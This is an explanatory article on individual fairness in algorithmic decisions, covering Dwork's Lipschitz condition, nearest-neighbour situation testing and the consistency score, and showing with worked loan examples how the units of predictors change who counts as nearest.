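# Nearest-neighbour individual fairness and its dependence on how predictors are scaled

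## The principle that similar people should be treated similarly

Individual fairness is the requirement that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar treatment. Computer scientists apply it to automated decisions, such as which applicants get a loan, an interview or a university place. To check it, an auditor compares people in pairs and needs a measure of their similarity. Auditors often use recorded attributes such as income and age, and count two people as similar when their values are close. How close the values are depends on the units and scaling of each attribute, so the same decisions about the same people can pass the check in one set of units and fail it in another.

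Suppose Ana and Ben ask the same bank for the same loan. Ana earns £30,000 a year and has held her job for five years. Ben earns £30,400 and has held his for five years and a month. The bank lends to Ben and turns Ana down. Ana can complain that her case was almost as strong as Ben's. She doesn't have to claim that she had a right to the loan or that the bank misjudged her chance of repaying it, and the bank might have had good reason to refuse them both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* classes such complaints as comparative, because they rest on how someone else fared. A complaint that the bank's model is inaccurate, or that nobody can explain its results, doesn't depend on how the bank treated anyone else.

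People can agree that similar applicants should get similar terms and still disagree about which applicants are similar. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs underwrote, was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. The New York State Department of Financial Services, in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), analysed the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The spouses who complained typically had different credit scores. In some cases only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. The couples judged their similarity by their shared finances, while the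 bankCompared each person's own borrowing history.

### From Aristotle to hiring tests

The principle is very old, and so is the disagreement about what makes people equal. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that quarrels arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. He writes that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but supporters of democracy identify merit with free status, supporters of oligarchy with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence. In his own quantitative account, a just distribution involves two people and two shares, and the ratio between the shares equals the ratio between the people.

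According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), the formula "like cases should be treated alike" appears in both Plato and Aristotle, but it gave little support to critics of slavery or poverty because a society could hold that slaves and the poor were not like their superiors. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* recounts how many later thinkers have objected that the idea is empty until someone says which similarities matter.

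After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment, psychologists who worked on hiring tests wanted a definition of unfair discrimination that they could calculate with. In 1966 Robert Guion proposed that an employer discriminates unfairly when two people with the same probability of succeeding in a job have different probabilities of getting it. He thus measured similarity by the chance of success and treatment by the chance of a job offer. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, identify this as a special case of what computer scientists now call individual fairness. Guion also saw that the definition is difficult to apply, because an employer can observe who succeeds after being hired, but can only estimate the probability of success beforehand, using a model. The definition also covers only people with exactly equal probabilities, so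 it doesn't apply to two candidates whose chances are 70% and 69%.

### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, supplied a rule for people who are close without being equal. It needs a few terms. A predictor is a recorded attribute of a person, such as income or age, that a decision rule may use. A decision rule, which they write M, takes a person x and returns Mx, a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes: for instance, an 80% chance of approval and a 20% chance of refusal. A similarity metric, written d, is a distance function on people. It gives each pair a number that is never negative, that is the same in both directions, and that is small when the two count as similar for the task. A separate distance, D, measures how far apart two sets of outcome probabilities are. The decision rule is fair if, for every pair of people x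 and y,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

The difference in how two people are treated may not exceed the distance between them. This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits the difference between outcomes to a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. Here the multiple is one.

Applying the condition requires a choice of D. The most familiar is total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose the bank's rule gives Ben an 80% chance of approval and Ana 50%. Their chances of approval differ by 0.3 and so do their chances of refusal, so D is half of 0.6, or 0.3. With only two outcomes, total variation always equals the difference in the chances of approval. If the metric puts Ana and Ben at a distance of 0.05, the rule violates the condition, since 0.3 is greater than 0.05. To comply, the bank would have to bring their chances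 within five percentage points of each other, for instance by giving Ana 75%.

The condition uses probabilities, even though banks do not usually draw lots, because a rule without chance can hardly satisfy it. If the bank approves everyone who earns £30,200 or more and refuses everyone else, then D is either 0 or 1 for each pair, and it is 1 for Ana and Ben. To satisfy the condition, any two people less than 1 apart would have to get the same decision. Moving the cut-off only changes which near neighbours it separates. A rule that uses probabilities can let the chance of approval rise gradually with income.

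The condition limits differences in people's chances, so similar people can still get opposite answers. If the bank gives Ana and Ben the same 50% chance, Ana may lose the draw and Ben may win it without violating the condition.

The condition also addresses only half of Aristotle's complaint. It sets an upper limit on differences in treatment but no lower limit, so unequals may receive equal shares. For example, a bank that refuses every applicant satisfies the condition under any metric.

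### Multiplying the metric by ten

If every distance is multiplied by ten, Ana and Ben are 0.5 apart instead of 0.05, and their 0.3 gap in treatment is within the limit. They no longer violate the condition, even though the bank has changed nothing and nobody has learned anything new about either applicant. Because total variation distance can never exceed 1, any two people who were originally at least 0.1 apart now satisfy the condition no matter how differently the bank treats them.

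Dwork and colleagues call it a weakness of total variation that it requires a metric scaled so that very similar people have a distance close to 0 and very dissimilar people a distance close to 1. The metric d must set the permitted gap in treatment for each pair, as well as rank pairs by similarity, so a distance of 0.05 allows a gap of up to five percentage points. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), Cynthia Dwork similarly described the metric as a limit on how much the treatment of any two people can differ.

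Their paper offers another choice of D that has no ceiling at 1. For each outcome, take the ratio of the two people's probabilities, larger over smaller, and then its natural logarithm; D is the largest of these. Ben's chance of approval is 1.6 times Ana's, which gives 0.47. Ana's chance of refusal is 2.5 times Ben's, which gives 0.92, so D is 0.92. People now count as similar when d is far below 1, and when d is far above 1 the condition hardly binds. The metric no longer has to fit between 0 and 1, but its scale matters as much as before:

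| Metric multiplied by | Distance between Ana and Ben | Total variation (D = 0.30) | Log ratio (D = 0.92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | violation | violation |
| 10 | 0.50 | compliance | violation |
| 20 | 1.00 | compliance | compliance |

Some later statements of the condition make this freedom explicit. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) defines individual fairness with an adjustable constant L, so that the gap in treatment may be at most L times the distance. Setting L to 10 has the same effect as multiplying the metric by 10. A claim that a decision rule "satisfies individual fairness" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes L or the unit of d.

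Multiplying the whole metric by a positive constant does not change the order of distances. If Ben was the applicant nearest to Ana before, he still is, so an audit that uses only nearest neighbours is unaffected. Rescaling only one predictor can change the order and make someone else Ana's nearest neighbour.

### Who decides, and who sets the metric

Dwork and colleagues did not expect the party that profits from a decision to judge its fairness. In their running example, from online advertising, a tracking network called [x+1] collected browsing history, location and shopping behaviour, and sorted people into 66 groups, one of them called "White Picket Fences". The bank Capital One used the groups to choose which credit card to show each visitor. In the paper's terms, the network is the data owner, a trusted party that holds the records, and the bank is the vendor, which wants to classify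 people for its own ends.

The vendor specifies a loss function, which gives the vendor's loss from assigning a particular outcome to a particular person. The data owner then looks for the decision rule with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair of people, which means 499,500 pairs for 1,000 people. Dwork and colleagues show that this search is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The vendor has considerable freedom in choosing its loss function. Under the same metric of creditworthiness, one lender may seek customers with poor credit and another may seek customers with good credit. But the Lipschitz condition applies however much the vendor would earn by distinguishing between two similar people.

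The paper envisages that a regulator would typically impose the metric, or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to continual revision. Dwork described this to Quanta Magazine as a "sunshine" policy, under which people should have the right to argue about the metric and influence how it changes.

Much of the principle's appeal is that it can catch unfairness that the more common group measures miss. Group fairness compares rates between groups, and its simplest version, statistical parity, requires that each group receive each outcome at the same rate. Suppose a firm has 100 minority applicants and 100 majority applicants, and interviews 20 of each. It picks the 20 best qualified from the majority and the 20 least qualified from the minority, so that it can later say that interviewing minority candidates is a waste of time. The rates are identical,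 but the best minority applicants are passed over while majority applicants just like them get interviews, which a metric of qualifications would reveal. Dwork and colleagues call this case a self-fulfilling prophecy, and had heard that some firms' hiring came close to it, with audits that counted minority interviews but took less care over who got them. Individual and group fairness can also conflict. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) discusses a male applicant who complains that an employer invited women with qualifications very similar to his. And where two groups differ greatly under the metric, as they may on standardised test scores, the Lipschitz condition permits very different admission rates.

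### The missing metric

The framework assumes that a metric exists for measuring how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues call this metric hypothetical in their abstract, and they describe justifying access to it as "one of the most challenging aspects" of the framework. Ideally it would capture the truth about who is similar to whom, but they expect that in practice it would be society's best current approximation. They suggest several possible sources for a metric. Lenders already use credit scores, and some colleges combine grades with test scores. Machine learning might produce distances between members of the same group, with human judgement supplying the distances across groups. A panel of experts could also judge pairs of people, though how few pairs would be enough is an open question. Dwork and colleagues leave these ideas for later work and do not build a metric for any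 real task.

Five years later, Dwork sounded less hopeful. She told Quanta Magazine that an admissions officer may face two students who have little in common but would be almost equally welcome, and the metric somehow has to reflect that. She doubted that people could agree on who should count as similar to whom, and had no idea how to get a good answer from machine learning. In *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern*, George reports that Dwork also worried, in a later talk, that the metric would have to come from a system that was already fair, and that such a system may not exist.

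An example from the original paper suggests why the recorded data cannot simply stand in for the similarity metric. In the example, the most talented students in a minority group go into science and engineering, while those in the majority go into finance. In a table with a column for subject, the strongest students of the two groups look different. A good metric for finding talent would treat them as similar, but constructing it requires knowing how each group steers its young people. The "awareness" in the paper's title refers to this knowledge. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) concludes more generally that in many realistic settings the right metric will not be a simple function of the predictors a decision rule uses.

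Few tasks come with an agreed metric, so people who want to test a decision rule have to devise their own. When *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) applies the Lipschitz condition to a small table of job applicants, it builds the distance d from the table's columns. For example, it divides the difference in two applicants' job experience by the largest such difference in the data. It then marks the pairs where D exceeds d. With a different formula for d, it could have marked different pairs.

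Maity (2026) writes in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* that auditors of larger systems rarely have metrics made for a particular application, so they commonly compare each person's prediction with the predictions for that person's k nearest neighbours, the k people at the smallest distance in the space of predictors. Maity describes the consistency score, which averages these comparisons over everyone, as among the most widely used measures of this kind. Such an audit does not require a regulator to approve a metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one. The software calculates distances between rows using whatever columns and units the table contains.

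## Measuring individual fairness with nearest neighbours

To find Ana's k nearest neighbours, an auditor calculates her distance from everyone else in the table and takes the k people with the smallest distances. The auditor also needs a rule for breaking ties. Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016) break them by row number in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*. The auditor then looks up what the bank decided for those k people.

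This is much less work than checking the Lipschitz condition for every pair. For 1,000 applicants, an audit with five neighbours each makes 5,000 comparisons instead of nearly half a million. The auditor also doesn't have to specify how large a difference in treatment is acceptable at each distance, because only the order of the distances matters. The auditor still has to choose k and a formula for the distance.

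### Situation testing

Situation testing began as a field method. As Qureshi and colleagues describe it, investigators match pairs of testers on every characteristic that might influence a decision except the one under suspicion, such as race or gender. The testers then try to rent the same flat or apply for the same job, and the investigators record who succeeds. In *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) replaced the testers with records of past decisions.

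Suppose Ana suspects that the bank refused her because she is a woman. The auditor separates the women in the table from the men, then finds the k women nearest to Ana and the k men nearest to Ana. The distance uses salary, time in the job and the other predictors, but not gender or the bank's decision. The test then compares two refusal rates:

difference = (refusal rate among the k women) − (refusal rate among the k men)

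If the bank refused nine of the 15 nearest women and three of the 15 nearest men, the difference in refusal rates is 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4. The calculation leaves out Ana's own result, which is the reason for her complaint, and uses her neighbours' results to check whether hers fits a pattern.

The test uses groups because a single man with Ana's profile might have got a loan by luck. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, add a confidence interval for the difference in refusal rates. At the usual 5% significance level, its lower end is the difference minus 1.645 times the square root of [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/k, where p and q are the two refusal rates and k is the number of people in each group. For Ana's 15 women and 15 men, the lower end is 0.13, so the auditor can reject the idea that the true difference is zero. With five of each and the same rates of 0.6 and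 0.2, the lower end is −0.07 and the auditor can't reject it. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that 30 is a common group size in situation testing outside computing. They expect the law to guide how large a difference must be to count. Even a significant result is only prima facie evidence, which a complainant would still have to argue in court.

An auditor can run the same test for everyone in the protected group. Luong and colleagues label each person whose neighbours show a significant difference in treatment, then train a model on the labels to describe who suffers discrimination. They also change the decisions about the labelled people before training a new decision rule, so that the rule does not learn the pattern. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, summarises the whole dataset by the share of refused people in the protected group for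 whom the difference reaches a chosen threshold.

All of this depends on who counts as near. Alvarez and Ruggieri use a distance that they say they took from the 2011 method. It handles one predictor at a time and then averages. For a numerical predictor, it takes the difference between two people and divides by the range, the gap between the largest and smallest values in the data. For a categorical predictor, such as occupation, it gives 0 if the two people match and 1 if they don't. (Their 2023 paper printed the categorical rule the wrong way round.)

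If salaries in the bank's table run from £10,000 to £90,000 and time in the job runs from 0 to 40 years, a £400 difference in salary between Ana and Ben contributes 0.005, and a one-month difference in time in the job contributes 0.002. If they have the same occupation, their distance is the average of 0.005, 0.002 and 0, or about 0.002. If Ana is a nurse and Ben is a driver, the mismatch contributes 1, as much as the difference between the highest and lowest salaries in the table, and their distance rises to 0.336. A nurse with Ana's time in the job who earns £50,000 is closer to her than Ben is, at 0.083.

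### Searching around a counterfactual profile

By looking for men with Ana's salary, the auditor assumes that being a woman has not affected her salary. If women in her field earn less than men for the same effort, the men who match her profile may be weaker candidates than she is. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) therefore proposed a counterfactual version of the test in a first, shorter paper of the same title. In this version, the auditor finds the nearest women in the usual way, but looks for men close to the profile the complainant would have had as a man.

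To construct that profile, the auditor needs a structural causal model, a set of equations for how gender affects each predictor. The auditor uses the woman's actual record to work out the part of her salary that the equations do not attribute to gender, then sets gender to male and runs the equations forward with that part unchanged. In the paper's example, a woman who earns $35,000 becomes a man who earns $50,796, and his account balance rises to $13,852. The auditor then looks for the k men nearest to him.

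They tried both versions on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. The simulation takes an average of $15,000 off women's salaries and lowers their balances too. The bank's rule never uses gender: it approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. It refuses 60.9% of the women and 39.2% of the men. The number of women for whom each test found a positive difference depended on k:

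| k | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55 | 288 |
| 30 | 65 | 313 |
| 50 | 84 | 342 |
| 100 | 107 | 395 |
| 250 | 204 | 534 |

At k = 15, the counterfactual version found all 55 women that the ordinary test found, and 233 more. For those 233, the bank had refused 92% of the nearest women and 99% of the nearest men, so the ordinary test showed no disadvantage. But the bank had refused only 5% of the men nearest to the women's counterfactual profiles. Those men earned about $11,000 more on average than the men in the ordinary comparison.

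The new profile does not guarantee a finding. The man who earns $50,796 reaches only about $120,000 under the bank's formula, so the bank would refuse him too, and presumably most men like him.

The method depends on its equations being correct. They were correct in the simulation because the data were generated from them. Alvarez and Ruggieri write that for real applicants the causal model has no ground truth and represents an agreed view of the problem, which may be wrong. A model that exaggerates the effect of gender would make the counterfactual men too well off, so the test would find too many cases of discrimination. People can disagree about what a woman would have earned as a man just as much as they disagree about which applicants are similar.

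The ordinary test found 55 cases even though it matches people on salary and balance, and two simulated applicants with the same salary and balance always get the same decision, whatever their gender. The averages for the two comparison groups suggest that the matched applicants were similar but not identical, and that they were close enough to the cut-off for a small difference to change the decision. The women in these groups had an average salary of $94,372 and an average balance of $26,093, which comes to about $224,800 on the bank's formula, just short of the cut-off. The men averaged about $227,900, just over the cut-off.

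Qureshi and colleagues make this objection in general terms: people in the same neighbourhood can still differ in ways that support different decisions. In their own version of the test, they draw one neighbourhood from both groups together and weight each member of the unprotected group by the odds from a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with those predictors belongs to the protected group. If women are the protected group, a man with a propensity score of 0.75 has odds of 3 to 1 and gets a weight of 3, while a man with a score of 0.25 gets a weight of one third. The men whose predictors most resemble those of women therefore count most in the comparison. The result still depends on which predictors go into the score, and Qureshi and colleagues want an expert in the field to choose them. They also warn that a remaining difference could come from something missing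 from the data.

### The consistency score

Situation testing needs a protected group. The consistency score doesn't, and it reduces a whole set of decisions to one number. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced it to evaluate a method whose main purpose was to re-encode people's records so that they reveal little about group membership, with a learned weight for each predictor. Cynthia Dwork was one of the co-authors. The score is

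C = 1 − (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − mᵢ|

where n is the number of people, yᵢ is 1 if the bank approved person i and 0 if it refused, and mᵢ is the mean decision of that person's k nearest neighbours. The sum runs over everyone in the table.

Suppose the bank refused Ana but approved three of her five nearest neighbours. The neighbours' mean is 0.6, which differs from Ana's 0 by 0.6, so her score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the bank had refused all five, she would score 1. The consistency score is the average of everyone's scores. A value near 1 means that most people got the same decision as most of their neighbours.

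That isn't quite the formula that Zemel and colleagues printed. Theirs subtracts the sum of the neighbours' decisions where it should subtract the mean, and divides by k only afterwards. For a refused person this makes no difference. For an approved person it produces nonsense:

| Person's decision | Approved neighbours out of five | Score as printed | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
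| Refused | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Approved | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Approved | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

An approved person whose five neighbours all got loans scores 0.2, while one whose neighbours nearly all failed to get one scores a perfect 1. The sum in the formula is almost certainly a typesetting error, since the paper says that values close to one indicate similar treatment of similar inputs. The documentation for version 0.3.0 of the open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) reproduced the formula with the sum. The documentation now gives the corrected form, with five neighbours as the default.

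Zemel and colleagues used the score to compare their method with three others on German credit records, US census records and hospital patients. Their method had the highest consistency on all three datasets. They searched the full dataset to get the most accurate neighbours, but they don't say which distance they used. They mention Euclidean (straight-line) distance only as an example of how to measure the distance between a person and a prototype, one of the reference points the model uses to re-encode people.

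Later work differs in how it specifies the distance used to find neighbours. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, say that the score uses Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences on each predictor. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses Euclidean distance and five neighbours. The function in AIF360 takes the predictors, the decisions and the number of neighbours, but has no setting for the distance. The Python toolkit fairdo finds neighbours with the scikit-learn library and doesn't specify a distance, so it uses the library's default, which is Euclidean.

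The choice of distance measure can change who is nearest. Suppose one applicant differs from Ana by 3 on each of two predictors, and another differs by 5 on the first and not at all on the second. Their Manhattan distances from Ana are 6 and 5, so the second applicant is nearer. Their Euclidean distances are about 4.2 and 5, so the first is nearer. Two auditors using different distance measures could both correctly compute "the consistency score with k = 5" for the same decisions and get different numbers.

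The choice of columns might also differ. Situation testing leaves the protected attribute out of the distance by design, whereas the toolkit functions use every column the auditor supplies. If those columns include gender, this increases the distance between women and men, so each woman's neighbours are more likely to be women.

Everyone is at distance zero from themselves, so a nearest-neighbour search returns each person as their own first neighbour unless it excludes them. Everyone then agrees with at least one neighbour. Fairdo avoids this by retrieving k + 1 neighbours and discarding the first.

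### What the score leaves out of the Lipschitz condition

Unlike the Lipschitz condition, which ties the permitted gap between two people's decisions to the distance between them, the consistency score uses distance only to pick the neighbours. Ana's five nearest neighbours might be almost identical to her, or they might be quite different because nobody in the table is like her. The same decisions produce the same score either way. In a crowded part of the table, a sixth person who is nearly as close as the fifth can be left out of the comparison.

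Auditors can restore some of the lost information. Qureshi and colleagues, and Alvarez and Ruggieri, both allow for a maximum distance beyond which someone can't count as a neighbour, though this leaves some people with few neighbours or none. *Reproducibility study of FairAC* (2024) uses a version of consistency that drops k and weights the gap between each pair of people by their similarity, so that close pairs count for more. This version requires a number for how similar each pair is, which auditors don't need for the nearest-neighbour method.

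Because the score ignores distance, it can also be high for sharp cut-offs, which can hardly satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Suppose 1,000 applicants have evenly spaced incomes, the bank approves everyone above a certain income, and k is 2. Only the last person below the line and the first person above it have a neighbour who received a different decision, and each of them has a gap of 0.5. The consistency score is therefore 0.999, even though the last person below the line is rejected and the applicant with the next higher income is approved.

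If a bank runs a lottery that gives every applicant the same 50% chance of a loan, it satisfies the Lipschitz condition under any metric. But the consistency score calculated from the actual decisions will be about 0.5, because on average half of each person's neighbours got the other result. If the bank approves a random 2% of applicants, the score is about 0.96. In general, a lottery that approves a share p of applicants has an expected score of 1 − 2p(1 − p). A score of 0.96 could therefore come from a careful rule or a random draw, so it means little without the approval rate.

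An auditor can avoid this problem by using the predicted probabilities instead of the decisions, but then differences can cancel out. Suppose a model gives Ana a 50% chance of repaying, gives two of her four nearest neighbours 10% and gives the other two 90%. The neighbours' mean is also 50%, so the formula in the AIF360 documentation gives her a perfect score of 1, even though the model's prediction for her differs from each neighbour's by 0.4. Fairdo's code compares her with each neighbour separately and then averages the gaps, so her score is 0.6.

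Žliobaitė also writes the score in this pairwise form. With yes-or-no decisions the two forms always agree, because a person's differences from the neighbours never have opposite signs and so can't cancel. With probabilities, the gap from the mean can be smaller than the average pairwise gap but never larger. Agreement with every neighbour therefore guarantees agreement with their mean, but not the reverse. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) establishes a similar one-way relation for its own score, which it therefore calls a relaxation of pairwise fairness.

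### Badly treated people in a good average

Individual fairness is supposed to protect each person, so an average over everyone is an odd way to check it. According to *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Waller and co-authors warned in 2025 that the averaging in the consistency score may obscure individual fairness and that the score is sensitive to the choice of metric.

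Suppose a bank approves 990 of 1,000 applicants and refuses the other ten for no good reason. The bank approved all five nearest neighbours of each refused applicant. Each refused applicant is also among the five nearest neighbours of five approved applicants, with no overlap between these groups of five. The ten refused applicants each have a gap of 1, the 50 approved applicants in these groups each have a gap of 0.2, and everyone else has a gap of 0, so the gaps add up to 20. The consistency score is 1 minus the average gap, or 1 − 20/1,000 = 0.98.

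Another bank could also score 0.98 without treating anyone so badly. If 100 of its 1,000 applicants each have one neighbour in five with a different decision, and the other 900 get the same decision as all their neighbours, the gaps again add up to 20. Ten people at the first bank, but none at this one, can complain that the bank rejected them and approved all five of the people most like them. Individual fairness was meant to address this kind of complaint.

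The individual gaps distinguish the two banks before the auditor averages them. An auditor could publish the distribution of these gaps, or count the people whose gap exceeds some threshold, much as situation testing counts complainants. At the first bank, the auditor would find ten people with the largest possible gap. Their cases would deserve a second look, but the gaps alone wouldn't prove that the bank treated them unfairly, since it may have had a reason that the table doesn't record.

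### Segregated neighbourhoods

Looking at each person's gap doesn't always reveal a disparity between groups. Žliobaitė describes a lender whose only predictor is where the applicant lives. All the white applicants live in one neighbourhood and all the non-white applicants live in another. The lender approves everyone in the first and refuses everyone in the second. Each applicant's nearest neighbours live in the same neighbourhood and got the same decision, so every individual gap is zero and the consistency score is a perfect 1. But the difference between the two groups' approval rates is also 1, the largest possible.

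Žliobaitė adds that a very large k would reveal the problem. With 100 applicants in each neighbourhood and k set to 150, each person's nearest neighbours are the other 99 applicants from the same area and 51 from across town, and the score falls to 0.66. But each person's neighbours then make up three quarters of the table, so the measure no longer compares similar people.

The metric is partly at fault. If the distance between the two neighbourhoods is large enough, the Lipschitz condition also allows these decisions. A metric based on applicants' ability to repay might have shown that many people in the two neighbourhoods were alike. The example is extreme, but Žliobaitė's warning applies to any data in which the protected attribute correlates strongly with legitimate predictors.

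Situation testing does detect this lender's discrimination. It compares each non-white complainant with the k nearest white applicants, even if they live across town, as they do here. The lender refused all of the complainant's nearest non-white neighbours and none of the nearest white ones, so the difference in refusal rates is 1. The test succeeds here because it doesn't limit how far away the white applicants can be. If the auditor sets a maximum distance shorter than the gap between the two neighbourhoods, the search finds no white applicants to compare with the complainant.

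## How units decide who is nearest

Audits that look for nearest neighbours commonly use Euclidean distance. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) gives it as an example for continuous predictors, and *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) uses it to compare each person with 100 neighbours. The auditor takes the difference between two people on each predictor, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root:

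d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₘ − yₘ)²]

Here m is the number of predictors, and x₁ and y₁ are the two people's values on the first predictor. If one predictor is measured in dollars and another in years, the formula adds squared dollars to squared years, so the result depends on the unit chosen for each predictor.

### Ana, Paul and Quinn

Suppose that in a new table Ana earns $50,000 and is 30, Paul earns $70,000 and is 32, and Quinn earns $52,000 and is 39. The bank approved Paul and refused Ana and Quinn.

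With income in thousands of dollars, Ana and Paul differ by 20 in income and 2 in age, so the distance between them is √(400 + 4), or about 20.1. Ana and Quinn differ by 2 in income and 9 in age, which gives √(4 + 81), or about 9.2, so Quinn is nearer. With income in tens of thousands, Paul's distance from Ana is √(4 + 4), or about 2.8, and Quinn's is √(0.04 + 81), or about 9.0, so Paul is nearer. With income in single dollars, the distances are almost exactly 20,000 for Paul and 2,000 for Quinn, so Quinn is nearer again, and age hardly affects the result.

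If the auditor uses one neighbour, Ana's own consistency is 1 when that neighbour is Quinn, because the bank refused them both. It is 0 when the neighbour is Paul. The score for the whole table changes too:

| Unit of income | Ana's nearest | Paul's nearest | Quinn's nearest | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Quinn | Quinn | Ana | 0.67 |
| $1,000 | Quinn | Quinn | Ana | 0.67 |
| $10,000 | Paul | Ana | Paul | 0 |

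In the first two rows, only Paul got a different decision from his nearest neighbour, but in the last row everyone did. The bank's decisions about the three people were the same in every row. Maity lists normalisation and other preprocessing among the things that can change a fairness assessment in this way without changing the model's predictions.

### The exchange rate between predictors

When income is measured in thousands of dollars and age in years, an income gap of $1,000 adds as much to the distance as an age gap of one year. The units set an exchange rate between the predictors, which is the amount of one that adds as much to the distance as one unit of the other. If income is measured in tens of thousands of dollars, the rate is $10,000 per year of age, and if it is measured in single dollars, the rate is $1 per year of age.

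The rate at which Ana's nearest neighbour switches is easy to find. Let e be the number of dollars that count as much as one year, and convert every age gap into dollars. Paul is nearer than Quinn when

20,000² + (2e)² < 2,000² + (9e)².

Collecting terms gives 396,000,000 < 77e², so Paul becomes nearer to Ana than Quinn is once a year of age counts for more than about $2,268. Quinn's nearest neighbour changes from Ana to Paul at about $3,162. Paul's changes from Quinn to Ana at about $1,300, but this doesn't affect the score because the bank refused both Quinn and Ana. So the table's consistency score is 0.67 below $2,268, 0.33 from there to $3,162, and 0 above that.

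Who is nearest depends only on the units of income and age relative to each other. If the auditor records income in thousands and age in months, a month counts for $1,000 and a year for $12,000, so Paul is nearer. If income is in tens of thousands and age is in decades, a year counts for $1,000 and Quinn is nearer. Leaving a column out is an extreme case of the same choice. Without age, a year counts for nothing and Quinn is nearest.

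Because the differences are squared, the exchange rate holds exactly only for two people who differ on one predictor. When they differ on both, an extra year matters more if the age gap is already large. At $1,000 a year, making Quinn one year older would add as much to the distance from Ana as raising Quinn's income by about $2,800. Making Paul one year older would add only as much as raising his income by $125. Manhattan distance doesn't square the differences, so its exchange rate is constant, but it still depends on units. Under Manhattan distance, Paul becomes nearer at about $2,571 a year.

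If nobody checks the units, a distance measure can weigh features against each other in odd ways. *K-Nearest Neighbors*, a chapter of an online machine learning textbook, compares one home with two others. The first differs from it by two bedrooms, for a distance of 2. The second differs by one bedroom and ten years in construction date, for a distance of about 10. In these units, one bedroom counts as much as one year of a building's age. According to the chapter, most people, especially those with children, would find the difference between two and four bedrooms far more significant than a ten-year difference in age.

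In the course notes *Scaling*, Turcotte (2025) predicts the price of a house with four rooms and 1,500 square feet from the price of its nearest neighbour. One candidate has eight rooms and 1,520 square feet and costs $520,000. The other has four rooms and 1,300 square feet and costs $390,000. In raw units, a room counts for one square foot, so the eight-room house is nearer, at a distance of 20.4 compared with 200. Turcotte then divides each predictor by its standard deviation, which makes a room count for 55 square feet. The four-room candidate becomes nearer once a room counts for more than about 50, so the predicted price falls by $130,000. A later sale could show which prediction was better, but an auditor who wants to know whether Paul or Quinn is more like Ana has no recorded answer to check against.

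The mathematical definition of a metric doesn't help choose a rate either. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* lists the usual requirements, including that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Euclidean distance meets all of them after any positive rescaling of the predictors.

Many researchers adjust for units before they look for neighbours. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, writes that the most common choice for comparing individuals is a Mahalanobis-type distance, which accounts for the variables' different scales. *B-Fair* (2026) uses one for this reason. Such methods remove the effect of the original units, but how much a difference in one variable counts relative to a difference in another then depends on how the data vary.

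### Comparisons that no change of units can reverse

Some comparisons come out the same however income and age are scaled. Suppose a fourth applicant, Rosa, earns $55,000 and is 41. Quinn is closer to Ana than Rosa is on both income ($2,000 away against $5,000) and age (nine years against 11), so Quinn dominates Rosa relative to Ana. One person dominates another, relative to a third, when the first is at least as close to the third on every predictor and closer on at least one.

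If one candidate dominates the other, the first is nearer whatever the units. If neither dominates, rescaling a single predictor can reverse their order, unless they are equally close on every predictor, in which case they stay tied in all units.

To prove this, let aⱼ be the gap between the target person and candidate A on predictor j, and let bⱼ be the gap for candidate B. Rescaling multiplies each predictor by some positive number sⱼ. Since taking a square root doesn't change an order, A is nearer than B when

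Σ sⱼ²(aⱼ² − bⱼ²) < 0.

Suppose A dominates B. Then no bracket is positive and at least one is negative. Multiplying the brackets by positive numbers can't change their signs, so the sum is negative and A is nearer whatever units are used.

If neither A nor B dominates and they aren't tied on every predictor, then A must be closer on at least one predictor and B on at least one other. Otherwise, one of them would be at least as close on every predictor and closer on at least one, so it would dominate. If we increase sⱼ for a predictor on which A is closer and leave the other scales alone, that predictor's negative term grows in size without limit while the rest of the sum stays the same. The total eventually becomes negative, which makes A nearer. Increasing the scale of a predictor on which B is closer makes B nearer in the same way. The proof also works for Manhattan distance, with gaps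 in place of squared gaps.

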